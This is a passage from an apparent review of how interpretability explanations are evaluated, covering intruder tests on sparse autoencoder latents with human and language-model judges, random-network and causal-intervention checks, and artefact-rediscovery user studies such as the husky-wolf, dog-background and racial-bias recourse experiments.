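Claude's scores correlated highly with the human scores but were mostly lower, so a fixed pass mark would reject some latents that people understand. Paulo and Belrose think it is good that Claude scored lower rather than higher, because this suggests that the models were not relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

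Two human judges scored 40 latents, with only three to five questions on each, and their scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. With only two judges, it is hard to tell whether Claude agrees with humans as well as humans agree with each other.

Other automated scores matched the human results less well. In fuzzing, a language model reads a description of the latent and decides whether a highlighted token activates it. Fuzzing scores correlated with human intruder accuracy at 0.69. In detection, the model only decides whether a passage contains any activating token, and the correlation was 0.50. Another method, which needs much less computation, uses a small text-embedding model to measure how similar the passages are. Its correlation was 0.48. Part of Claude's advantage must come from doing the same task as the people.

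### When no person takes the test

Later studies have adopted the five-passage format with a language model as the only judge. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies it to a method that splits a network's parameters, instead of its activity, into components. Llama 3.3 70B judges 200 components for each method, answering ten questions about each component. The intruder comes from a component that is active about as often as the one under test, so the judge can't find it from a difference in frequency alone.

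The paper also notes that the intruder score cannot detect redundant components. If 200 components covered only ten themes, with 20 components each, a randomly chosen intruder would share the theme of the other passages about one time in ten. A perfect judge would have to guess on those questions but would still score about 92%. The paper therefore adds a separate measure of how much the components overlap.

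Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the intruder test to a sparse autoencoder for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Proteins are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid, and each link in the chain is called a residue. The autoencoder used 2,048 latents to represent the activity at one of the model's middle layers.

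Each question showed five stretches of 33 residues, four that activated the latent and one intruder, with the relevant residues highlighted. Each stretch came with the protein's name and notes on nearby features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all the questions, with no human participants. The researchers counted a latent as interpretable if Claude found the intruder at least half the time.

Of the 141 latents, 17 (12%) passed. Each was tested on 24 to 54 questions, and 61 scored significantly above the chance level of 20%, so a lower threshold would have passed more. The researchers drew the latents from those that are active relatively rarely, so 12% is not an estimate for the whole autoencoder. It is also not evidence that Boltz-1 is harder to interpret than SmolLM2, because the two tests differed in judge, material and selection.

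Claude's answers mostly depended on which amino acid the highlights fell on. Claude was right on 34.3% of all 5,640 questions, while a simple rule that only compared the highlighted amino acids was right on 36.3%. Of the 17 latents that passed with Claude, 16 also passed with the rule. On the 150 questions where the intruder happened to have the same most common amino acid as the genuine stretches, Claude scored 15.3%, no better than guessing. Claude was instructed to consider the amino acid before anything more complex, which probably contributed.

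A latent that always highlights the same amino acid is interpretable in the sense that it follows a real pattern, but some latents appeared to respond to something more specific. In a separate step, Claude wrote a description of each latent, and the researchers checked the descriptions against a protein database. The database supported 11 of the 16 descriptions that named a testable context, such as sites that bind zinc. One latent was active on a particular histidine in nine of the 23 occurrences of a motif common in a family of enzymes. Another failed the intruder test with a score of 42%, but it was about six times as likely to be active at zinc-binding sites as at other residues of the same kinds.

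In an early version of the test, Claude's answers were limited to 16 tokens, and it scored only 17% on 20 latents that the researchers knew to track a single amino acid. With a limit of 512 tokens, it scored 97% on the same latents. Without these known cases, low scores caused by the token limit would have looked like evidence that the latents were meaningless.

The other fault was that the positions of the highlights could reveal the intruder. The genuine stretches were centred on the residue where the latent was most active, so their middle residue was always highlighted. If the intruder's highlights were placed at random, its middle residue usually wasn't highlighted. A rule that used only the positions of the highlights then found the intruder 80.4% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook fixed this by copying the pattern of highlights from another genuine stretch onto the intruder, which reduced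 the rule's success rate to 20.4%.

Paulo and Belrose also placed the intruder's highlights at random, and they report no similar check. Highlight position may have been less of a clue in their passages, depending on where in the 32 tokens the activating words tended to fall. Answering their questions from highlight position alone would show how much of the 65% could have come from that clue.

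## Does spotting the intruder show that the explanation is true of the model?

An explanation of a classifier might be that one latent detects stripes and the classifier uses it to recognise tigers. This is correct only if three things are true. The images that illustrate the latent must share a property people can see. The latent must respond to that property, rather than to something that usually accompanies it. The classifier's output must also depend on the latent, so that "tiger" becomes less likely when the latent is inactive.

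An intruder score is direct evidence only that the items share something visible. How much it reveals about the latent depends on how the experimenter chose the items.

Paulo and Belrose chose their passages by the model's activations, so the latent was active on every genuine passage but not on the intruder. People who find the intruder have probably recognised a property that goes with the latent's activity, which is some evidence that the latent responds to that property. But the latent may respond to something else that often appears with it. Participants also never see passages that have the property but don't activate the latent.

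Clustering gives weaker evidence. ACE groups image segments that produce similar activity in the network, so a high score shows that people also see these segments as similar. The network may not have a single feature that is active on all of them. If the software grouped segments by colour, or used a different network to group them, the score would not depend on the model being explained.

A written label can have the same problem. An experimenter could take the label "pointed ears", search a photo library for four matching pictures and add a picture of a spaniel. Participants would do well whatever classifier she was trying to explain. If she instead picks the pictures by the latent's activity and shows the label as a hint, the score depends on both the model and whether the label fits.

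None of these versions tests whether the model's output depends on the feature, because participants never see an output and the experimenter never changes anything inside the model.

### Pointed ears

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs, and one of its latents is most active on photographs of animals with pointed ears. Participants see four photographs that activate the latent and one that doesn't, and they find the intruder 95% of the time. The experimenter concludes that the classifier recognises cats by their ears.

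She then covers the ears in 200 photographs of cats. The classifier's average confidence in "cat" stays at 0.93. Covering the whole face lowers it to 0.41, so the method can detect a part that matters. The intruder score was still correct, because the photographs do share pointed ears, but she has no evidence that the classifier needs the ears to recognise a cat.

Next, she can check whether the latent is still active in the masked photographs. If it is, it probably responds to something other than ears, such as the shape of the head. If not, either the classifier ignores the latent or the rest of the face provides enough evidence without it. To find out which, she can cover the eyes and whiskers as well, then compare photographs with and without visible ears. If confidence is 0.70 with ears and 0.45 without, the classifier uses ears when it has little other evidence.

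Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, also warn that a language model may use a feature but not need it, because other pathways carry the same information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore recommends checking a feature's necessity (whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses), sufficiency (whether the feature can represent the concept alone) and specificity (whether the feature's effect matches the concept). The ears in the example could fail the necessity check even though the classifier uses them.

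Covering part of a picture may affect many latents at once. To test a single latent k, researchers can change the activity inside the network. In the notation used earlier for sparse autoencoders, they replace the list of activations e with

e′ = e − zₖdₖ

This removes only the latent's contribution. Replacing e with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus latent k, would also delete whatever the autoencoder did not capture, and Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the output might change for that reason alone.

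### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random parameters has learned no skills, so its latents cannot explain any. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such networks as a baseline in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent and then did the fuzzing task.

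In the larger models, latents from the random copies scored about as well as latents from the trained models. Scores were close to chance only in a control where the model received a new random list of numbers for a word each time the word appeared.

A likely explanation is that a random network still receives the same numbers whenever it reads the same word. Random layers change these numbers but tend to keep different words distinguishable, so an autoencoder can find latents that are active on particular words. Heap and colleagues use small artificial examples to show that this is plausible, though they have not confirmed that it accounts for their results. Latents in the random copies tended to be active on only one or a few distinct words, while latents in the later layers of the trained models were active on a wider range of words.

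A description such as "active on this word" can therefore be true of a random network. The latent responds to something visible that the examples share, but that response plays no part in anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues did not run an intruder test, and fuzzing scores agree only moderately well with human intruder scores. Single-word latents should still be easy in an intruder test, because all four genuine passages would have the same word highlighted.

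The result does not hold in every case. Random copies of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably worse than the trained versions, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in single-layer models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Whether a high score reflects learning depends on the model and the data, so it is worth running the same intruder test on a random copy and reporting both scores.

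In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. They gave each latent a random direction and let training move it only a limited distance. A language model then used descriptions of the latents to predict which texts would activate them. The restricted autoencoder scored 0.87 and an ordinary one 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5.

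This comparison is less damaging than it first appears. The restriction kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows up to 36% of its squared length to come from training. In another version, the researchers randomly set and then froze the part of the autoencoder that determines which texts activate each latent. Only about 30% of those latents scored above 0.7, so descriptions were much less successful when training had little influence on what activated a latent.

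### Changing the feature

Some latents correspond closely to a word in the input but do little to make the model produce that word. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) lists the 20 tokens that each latent's direction would most strongly promote in the output. A latent's input score is the share of its strongest activating tokens that appear in this list. Its output score measures how much more likely the top token in the list becomes when the researchers amplify the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They tested 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, and few scored high on both measures. Input scores were highest in early layers and output scores in late ones.

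One early latent is active on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. An intruder test on this latent would probably be easy, because the genuine passages would all contain that word. Amplifying the latent moderately had no clear effect on the model's writing, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school".

Arad and colleagues treat this as a failure to steer the model, and it is one if the goal is to make the model write about the word "primary". But "school" often follows "primary", so later layers seem to use the latent as a sign that the previous word was "primary". The output depends on the latent, at least when the latent is very active. A low output score shows that a latent does not promote its own words, but the model may still use it.

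*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives an example closer to the pointed ears. GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, completed sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the right answer is "Anna". Munigety found latents that responded very strongly to particular names. Removing one lowered the relevant name's score by 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.7 for the right name over the wrong one. The model still got 98% of the sentences right after 15 such latents were removed together, so the latents contribute to the answer but the model can nearly always do without them.

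When Munigety varied the names or wording of the sentences, the latents' effects on the output weakened considerably, even where their activity did not. An intruder test could not detect this because its items depend only on what activates the latent. The study was small and used one old model, and its exact figures may not carry over to others.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, made a broader comparison using 90 sparse autoencoders for three language models. For each autoencoder, they measured how well descriptions of its latents predicted the latents' activity, and how well amplifying latents steered the model's writing towards a chosen concept. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs the autoencoder with the better descriptions also steered better, compared with 50% if the two measures were unrelated.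 When they selected the latents with the largest effects on the model's next word, the correlation fell to about zero. A language model judged both measures, so human intruder scores might predict steering better.

Interventions can also mislead, as in a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. Changing activity along one direction altered a model's answer as predicted. But the direction combined a component that tracked the relevant concept but had no connection to the output with another that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The intervention passed information from the first component to the second, along a route the model did not usually use.

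Korznikov and colleagues found a related problem with a test that edits facts. The experimenter replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says people there speak French. Their restricted autoencoder scored 0.73 on this test and the ordinary one scored 0.72. A successful edit shows that changing those latents can change the output, but the model's own computation may work differently.

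### Changing one attribute at a time

Intervening on a latent does not establish what it responds to, which is hard to determine from ordinary data because properties often occur together. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an autoencoder trained on text in which profession and gender are strongly correlated. A latent from that autoencoder may behave differently on text without the correlation.

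Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* with pairs of images that differ in one attribute. They used an image generator to edit photographs of birds, for example changing a plain breast to a spotted one while keeping the bird's pose and the background. In a second set, they removed one kind of object from everyday scenes. After checking for faulty edits, they kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs.

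The researchers first used ordinary labelled photographs to match each attribute with the latents that best indicated its presence. They allowed several latents per attribute, since one might respond to stripes and another to the belly. They then checked whether these latents changed as expected between the two images of a pair. The score is

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

A pair counts as +1 towards Δadd if the latents for the new attribute switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 if they stay the same. Δadd is the average over all pairs, and Δrem is the same average for the latents of the old attribute. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" latents switch on 40 times and off 5 times, while the "plain" latents switch off 30 times and on 5 times. Then Δadd is 0.35, Δrem is −0.25 and the score is 0.60, out of a maximum of 2.

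Scores were close to zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, which some other measures barely distinguished from trained autoencoders. On the bird images, one common type of autoencoder matched the labels better as it grew to 2,048 latents, but its score on the edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. Many of the matched latents probably responded to something that accompanied the attribute in ordinary photographs. An intruder test with ordinary photographs has the same weakness, because four spotted birds may also share a habitat or a body shape.

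The edits are not perfect. Annotators rechecked bird pairs that had passed the automatic check and rejected about 11% of them. The method also covers only labelled attributes. It shows what changes a latent, but not whether the vision model's output, or any classifier that uses it, depends on that latent.

### Better intruder questions

Better question design can prevent some wrong conclusions. Suppose the passages that activate a latent for the past tense are all football reports. People could then pick out a recipe as the intruder by its topic, without noticing the tense. A hard negative avoids this by resembling the genuine items in everything except the property being tested. Here it would be a football report in the present tense. Lamsiyah and colleagues count hard negatives as part of the stronger evidence for a description, and consider a label based only on selected activating examples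 weak evidence.

Edited images can provide very close hard negatives. An experimenter could take a picture of a spotted bird that activates the latent, make the bird's breast plain, confirm that the latent no longer activates, and use the edited picture as the intruder. She should also edit the genuine pictures in some irrelevant way, because participants might otherwise look for signs of editing.

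Differences in length are easier to remove. Experimenters can cut all passages to the same length or, in image studies, use crops of the same size and sharpness.

Highlights need more care because they can give away the intruder. Copying the pattern of highlights from a genuine item, as in the protein study, stops their position from being a clue, but the highlighted words can still be one. Paulo and Belrose highlighted random tokens, which might be "the" and "of" when the genuine passages have more meaningful words highlighted. A participant could then pick the intruder because its highlights look arbitrary, without recognising any theme. Highlighting the tokens that activate some other latent would make the intruder look as coherent as the other passages.

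Showing only the strongest activations makes a latent look more consistent than it is. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that descriptions scored significantly lower on randomly selected text than on a mixture that included the strongest examples, although the latents still did better than the baselines. Drawing items from every level of activation, as Paulo and Belrose did, shows more accurately how consistent a latent is.

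But even then, every genuine item is one that activated the latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new texts resembling a latent's activating examples, then checked whether the latent activated on them. Many interpretable latents often failed to activate. Human judges confirmed that the texts that failed to activate a latent did resemble the originals. So a latent might pass an intruder test with the explanation "months" but fail to activate on many mentions of months. Testing it on new texts would reveal this, but adding more intruder questions of the same kind would not.

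A low score can also mislead, because a feature may matter to the model even if people cannot see it in the items. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some latents they could not match to any label may represent low-level or background properties that are important to the model, though they have not tested this. Arad and colleagues found a latent that promoted forms of the word "hair", none of which were among the tokens that activated it most strongly. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. People who saw only the activating texts might find no theme, or one unrelated to hair.

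The remedy is to test the latent's effects too. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a written description two scores. The first measures whether texts generated to fit the description activate the latent. The second measures whether a language model can use the description to tell texts produced by amplifying that latent from texts produced by amplifying random ones. An intruder test could also use such texts, showing participants four generated with one latent amplified and a fifth generated with another. A high score would show that the latent has a recognisable effect on the output.

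### The case for recognisable features

Paulo and Belrose call a latent interpretable if people can recognise the texts that activate it, and their test measures this fairly directly. They do not present the test as a measure of how a latent affects the output, and they acknowledge that scores based on predicting a latent's activity are correlational and may miss its causal effects.

Knowing whether people can recognise a feature is useful, whatever else is true of it. A feature that means nothing to anyone cannot help a user understand a decision, however strongly it affects the output. Recognisable features can also be useful when the output does not depend on them. For example, if a latent is reliably active on questions about medication, a company could use it to send those questions to a pharmacist. The company would need to know how often the latent misses such questions, but not whether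 the model uses the latent when it writes an answer.

Finding one intruder among five items is also an easy form of prediction. If people could accurately predict how active a latent would be, their predictions could replace the real values while the model was running, and the model should work almost as well. Paulo and Belrose tried a version of this in earlier work, with mostly negative results. People can recognise many latents from examples without knowing how active those latents will be on each word of a new text.

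## How is an artefact planted, and how is finding it scored?

Artefact rediscovery needs a model with a known quirk, whereas an intruder test needs only a well-chosen set of items. Nauta and colleagues list four papers that used it, and these differ considerably in what the researchers changed and what they asked participants.

### Planting the artefact

The experimenter first chooses an artefact that people can recognise and describe. It should also be hard to guess without seeing an explanation. Many people would guess that a classifier recognises cows by the grass they stand on, but few would guess that it uses a watermark in the lower left corner of the image.

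Next, she alters the training data or the model. For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained the husky-and-wolf classifier described earlier on 20 photographs, which they chose by hand so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. The link between artefact and class can also be weaker. In an experiment with simulated users, they added ten meaningless features to product reviews, and each feature appeared in 10% of the training reviews in one class and 20% in the other. Experimenters can also use training data to plant a trojan, which makes a model give a chosen output whenever a particular trigger appears.

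Other researchers changed the model or its training. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, damaged working networks by shuffling some of their parameters. Sydorova, Poerner and Roth (2019), in *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, stopped a model's training early. Neither change creates a quirk that a participant could name, so people in both studies compared explanations of a better and a worse model. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, hand-wrote a set of decision rules that favoured one racial group.

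A model trained on altered data may not learn the artefact, or may learn something slightly different, so the experimenter has to check what it learned. Ribeiro and colleagues tried their classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The artefact was a little broader than snow, so a participant who answered "the pale ground" would also be right.

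A stronger check changes only the artefact. For the classifier that relies on a watermark to recognise trucks, the experimenter could add the mark to 100 photographs of cars and remove it from 100 photographs of trucks. Suppose the classifier then labels 95 of the cars "truck" but still recognises 90 of the trucks. The mark is enough to produce the answer "truck", but the classifier can usually recognise trucks without it. An explanation that highlights a truck's wheels might therefore also be correct.

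She then trains a clean control model in the same way, on data without the artefact. In the watermark example, she could put the mark on the same number of pictures in each class. The two sets of pictures would look alike, but in the control set the mark would not help predict the class. False discoveries are a real risk, and Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that their own method may report biases that don't exist.

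Finally, the researcher randomly assigns participants who don't know what the artefact is to see explanations of either the model with the artefact or the clean one. Another group should see the same inputs and outputs without explanations, since the inputs and outputs alone may reveal the artefact.

### What each answer format lets people guess

With free text, participants describe in their own words what the model relies on. They are unlikely to guess a watermark by luck, but they may guess a plausible artefact. In the husky study, 12 of 27 participants mentioned snow before they had seen any explanation, and all of them speculated about other patterns too. Asking for the single most likely reason would stop people from scoring by listing several. Raters also have to judge the answers. Ribeiro and colleagues used three raters and took the majority view, while Rawal and Lakkaraju used two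 and dropped the one response on which the raters disagreed.

Multiple choice is easier to score and has a known chance level, but participants can see from the options what to look for. Someone who would not have noticed a small watermark may search for one after seeing it on the list. The wrong options also have to be about as plausible as the right one, or participants can find the answer by elimination.

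When participants choose the better of two models, guessing is right half the time. They don't have to identify the artefact, because they can pick the model whose explanations look more sensible. They might also pick the model that gets more of the displayed examples right. Singh and colleagues prevented this by showing two examples in each question, with each model right on one of them.

Asking whether a model should be deployed comes closest to a decision someone might face at work, but people can reject a model for reasons unrelated to the artefact. In the husky study, 17 of the 27 participants did not trust the classifier even before they saw explanations, although only 12 had mentioned snow. They had just seen it misclassify two of ten photographs, which was enough reason to distrust it.

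### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate H is the share of people shown the planted model who report the artefact. The false-alarm rate F is the share of people shown the clean model who report the same thing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, combines the two into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. If 70% of participants report the artefact in the planted model and 40% report it in the clean one, d′ is 0.52 − (−0.25), or about 0.78. A d′ of 0 means that people report the artefact equally often whether or not it is there.

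Suppose a second type of explanation raises the hit rate to 90% but also raises the false-alarm rate to 70%. Its d′ is 1.28 − 0.52, or about 0.76. People find the artefact more often because they are more willing to report it in any model, and they are no better at telling the two models apart. An experimenter without a clean model would see only the rise from 70% to 90% and conclude that the second type was better.

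These figures are imprecise in small studies. The 95% confidence interval around a d′ of 0.78 runs from about 0 to 1.6 with 20 people in each group, and from about 0.4 to 1.1 with 100 in each. Rates of 0% and 100% have no finite z value, so researchers often add 0.5 to the number of reports and 1 to the number of people. Twenty hits out of 20 then count as 97.6%.

When participants see both models side by side and must say which one has the artefact, their general tendency to report artefacts no longer affects the score. In theory, a d′ of 0.78 corresponds to about 71% correct in that format.

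A participant may also report a different quirk in the clean model, such as reliance on the sky. This is still a false discovery, but the experimenter should record it separately because F covers only the planted artefact.

### The early studies

None of the four papers measured false alarms on a clean model, though three of them included a comparison between two models:

| Study | What the researchers altered | Group without explanations | Clean control model |
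|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, huskies | Choice of training photographs | No, but the same people answered before seeing explanations | No |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, text | Training text, with misleading words removed for one model | No | A partly cleaned model, shown alongside |
| Singh and colleagues | Parameters of trained networks | No | The undamaged network, shown alongside |
| Sydorova and colleagues | Length and stages of training | No | The fully trained model, shown alongside |
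| Rawal and Lakkaraju | Hand-written rules, then two trained models | No | No |

The 27 participants in the husky study were graduate students who had taken a graduate machine learning course. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. The classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart.

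They then answered the same questions about the same photographs with explanations from LIME, the method the paper introduced. LIME hides different parts of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The parts with the largest weights form the explanation.

After participants saw the explanations, the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Some of the change could come from a second look at the two mistakes, or from being asked again, which may suggest that the first answer was wrong. Those effects probably don't explain why 13 more people mentioned snow, but measuring them would have required a group that saw the photographs twice without explanations.

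For the text study, Ribeiro and colleagues used an artefact that was already in the data. A classifier had to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and the posts contained clues that would be useless elsewhere, such as authors' names. They trained one classifier on the original posts and another after removing many of these clues by hand. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

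Workers on Mechanical Turk saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with up to six words highlighted in each. They then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The study had four versions, each with 100 workers. The explanations came from LIME or a simpler method, and the documents were either random or selected to cover as many important words as possible. Workers did well in every version, and best with LIME and selected documents. Anyone relying on accuracy on held-out posts would have picked the wrong classifier.

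The workers only needed to know that an author's name is a poor guide to whether a text is about atheism. They didn't need to know anything about machine learning. Picking the more sensible explanation was a good strategy here because the better classifier also used the more sensible words.

In a follow-up, workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Accuracy on the web pages improved over three rounds, each taking an average of 3.6 minutes per person. The score here depends on what participants do with the explanation, so nobody has to judge the wording of their answers.

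#### Comparing a strong model with a weak one

Singh and colleagues tested a method that groups neighbouring words or pixels into larger and larger units and scores each group's contribution to the output. They compared it with three methods that don't build this hierarchy. The models classified film reviews, handwritten digits and photographs. Shuffling a quarter of the parameters in the digit network reduced its accuracy from 97.7% to 79.6%. In the photograph network, shuffling just 0.8% reduced accuracy from 42.8% to 32.3%.

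Eleven graduate students each made 36 choices between a strong model and its damaged version, which gave 33 answers for each combination of method and dataset. Random guessing would produce 22 or more correct answers out of 33 about 4% of the time, so about two-thirds of the answers for a method had to be correct for its result to be distinguishable from chance.

On film reviews, the hierarchical method did significantly better than two of the other methods but not the third, which uses the same scores without the hierarchy. On photographs, it was the only method to beat chance, but its lead over the others was not statistically significant (p between 0.07 and 0.15). The methods differed little on digits.

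The students also ranked the methods by how much each made them trust a model. For photographs, the hierarchical method averaged a rank of 3.5 out of 4, significantly ahead of the rest. This preference was much clearer than the students' choices between models could justify.

Each model was right on one of the two examples, so participants could not tell which was stronger by counting correct outputs. But they could see the predicted classes, and the type of mistake might have helped them, since confusing two similar birds looks more forgivable than confusing a bird with a balloon. A group without explanations would have shown whether the type of mistake helped.

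Sydorova and colleagues removed that clue by using only questions to which both models gave the same answer, whether right or wrong. The models filled in a name missing from a sentence, using a database and a collection of texts. The full model had an F1 score of 40 out of 100, and the under-trained one scored 23. F1 combines the share of the right answers that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. For each model, participants saw the five facts that an explanation method ranked as most important to the answer.

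The 25 participants were computer science students, researchers and IT professionals, who completed 200 tasks for each of three methods. They chose one of five options, ranging from "definitely left" to "definitely right". A definite vote for the better model scored 1 point, an undecided vote 0.5 and a definite vote for the worse model 0, with 0.75 and 0.25 for the options in between. An average of 0.5 therefore means no preference overall.

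| Explanation method | Favoured the better model | Undecided | Favoured the worse model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (the model's own weighting of facts) | 19.5% | 31.0% | 49.5% | 0.386 |
| LIME | 23.5% | 47.5% | 29.0% | 0.476 |
| Input perturbation (removing one fact at a time) | 16.5% | 73.0% | 10.5% | 0.524 |

Sydorova and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that input perturbation enabled participants to identify the better model. In 120 of the 200 tasks, the method produced identical lists for both models, which gave participants no basis for choosing. Participants chose a model in 54 tasks and picked the better one in 33 of them. Random guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time.

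With attention, they favoured the worse model by a wide margin. This may be because the question asked which list explained the answer better, without mentioning model quality. A poorly trained model can still produce a list that seems relevant, so these votes mostly measure coherence.

The researchers also ran an automated test, in which they mixed each question's facts with fake ones and checked whether a method ranked a real fact first. Input perturbation did so 97% of the time, LIME 85% and attention 78%. Participants' scores put the three methods in the same order, which the researchers take as support for the automated test. However, two rankings of three methods would match by chance one time in six, and participants' scores for LIME and input perturbation did not differ significantly.

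#### Detecting a racial bias

Recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a better decision from a model. Rawal and Lakkaraju developed AReS, which summarises this advice as if-then rules for groups of people. For the user study, they wrote a set of bail rules under which people who were not Caucasian had to change twice as many things as those who were. For example, a Caucasian defendant might need only a job, while others needed both a job and property.

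Twenty-one participants were randomly assigned to see either the AReS rules, arranged by race, or averages of the individual advice produced by a method called AR-LIME. They were first asked whether the model was biased against a particular racial group, answering "yes", "no" or "hard to determine", and then described the bias. Of those who saw the AReS rules, 90% detected the bias and 70% described it correctly. Two of the ten who saw the AR-LIME averages detected it, and none described it correctly.

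Rawal and Lakkaraju acknowledge that the averages from AR-LIME were incorrect and misleading. AReS had recovered the hand-written rules exactly, so the AReS group was in effect reading the model itself. The experiment shows that people can spot a bias in a short, accurate list of rules, but the AR-LIME group may have done worse than people with no explanation would have.

Participants also learned from the first question what to look for. Anyone who expected to find bias in a study about racial bias could answer "yes" without studying the rules. The study had no fair model for comparison, so the researchers could not tell how many participants did this. The description is better evidence because participants had to say how the groups differed.

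Another 36 participants took the same test on two trained models, which the researchers had made biased by trial and error. On a neural network, 88.9% detected the bias with AReS and 44.4% with AR-LIME. The percentages in this test fit groups of nine, which would mean eight people and four. If the two methods were equally effective, a gap at least this large in favour of AReS would still occur about 7% of the time. On a simpler logistic regression model, 88.9% detected the bias with each method, but 66.7% described it correctly with AReS and 44.4% with AR-LIME.

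Researchers are still developing such summaries for finding bias. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than earlier methods on how often the advice works and how much effort it takes to follow. Neither measure tests whether a reader would notice a bias.

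## Do people find the artefact when the examples they see contain it?

Artefact rediscovery should be easiest when the examples participants see contain the artefact. If a classifier relies on a watermark and participants see watermarked photographs, the explanation only has to draw their attention to the mark. Four studies from 2020 to 2022 tested people on roughly this kind of task, with better controls than most of the early studies. Their exact scores are out of date because they used the models and explanation methods of that period, but the studies are still useful for understanding what makes an artefact easy or hard to find.

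### Heatmaps or predicted labels?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of participants had some experience with machine learning. Each question showed photographs of four dogs with the classifier's answers and heatmaps. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the classifier was ready to sell, and gave a reason.

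The classifier had to recognise ten dog breeds. The researchers tested a normal version and four faulty conditions. In the first, they gave each breed its own background in the training photographs, such as a canyon for beagles and a motorway for pugs. In the second, they shuffled the training labels. In the third, they reset the classifier's last layer to random values. In the fourth, they showed a normal classifier breeds that were not in its training data.

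Of the four faults, only the backgrounds are the kind of artefact an explanation needs to reveal. The other three make the classifier give wrong answers, and participants rejected it in all three cases. They mostly said they did so because of the predicted labels, since anyone who sees "beagle" under a picture of a pug can reject the classifier without a heatmap.

Labels were much less help with the backgrounds, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training ones and the classifier could therefore get the breeds right. The mean ratings depended on which heatmap people saw:

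| Heatmap method | Normal classifier | Classifier that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The gradient method measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output. SmoothGrad averages this over many noisy copies of the picture, and Integrated Gradients adds it up while fading the picture in from a plain image, usually a black one.

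The ratings for the background classifier suggest that people used the heatmaps to judge it. With two of the methods, they rated it well below the normal classifier, and most said that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the two classifiers about the same. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective models from the heatmaps and relied mainly on the labels, which is a fair summary of the results for the other three faults.

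The study had no group without heatmaps, so some of the suspicion might have come from the odd backgrounds in the photographs, such as a motorway behind a pug. But the people who saw Integrated Gradients heatmaps also saw odd backgrounds, and they judged the faulty classifier no more harshly than the normal one.

Even with the better heatmaps, the ratings were widely spread and some participants would still have sold the classifier. Those participants may have noticed the artefact anyway. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) decided not to ask about deployment in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* because people in their pilot studies approved models they knew to be biased.

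### Telling people what to look for

A second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added a group without explanations and varied whether participants knew what might be wrong. The researchers planted three artefacts in image classifiers, each tied to one class: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

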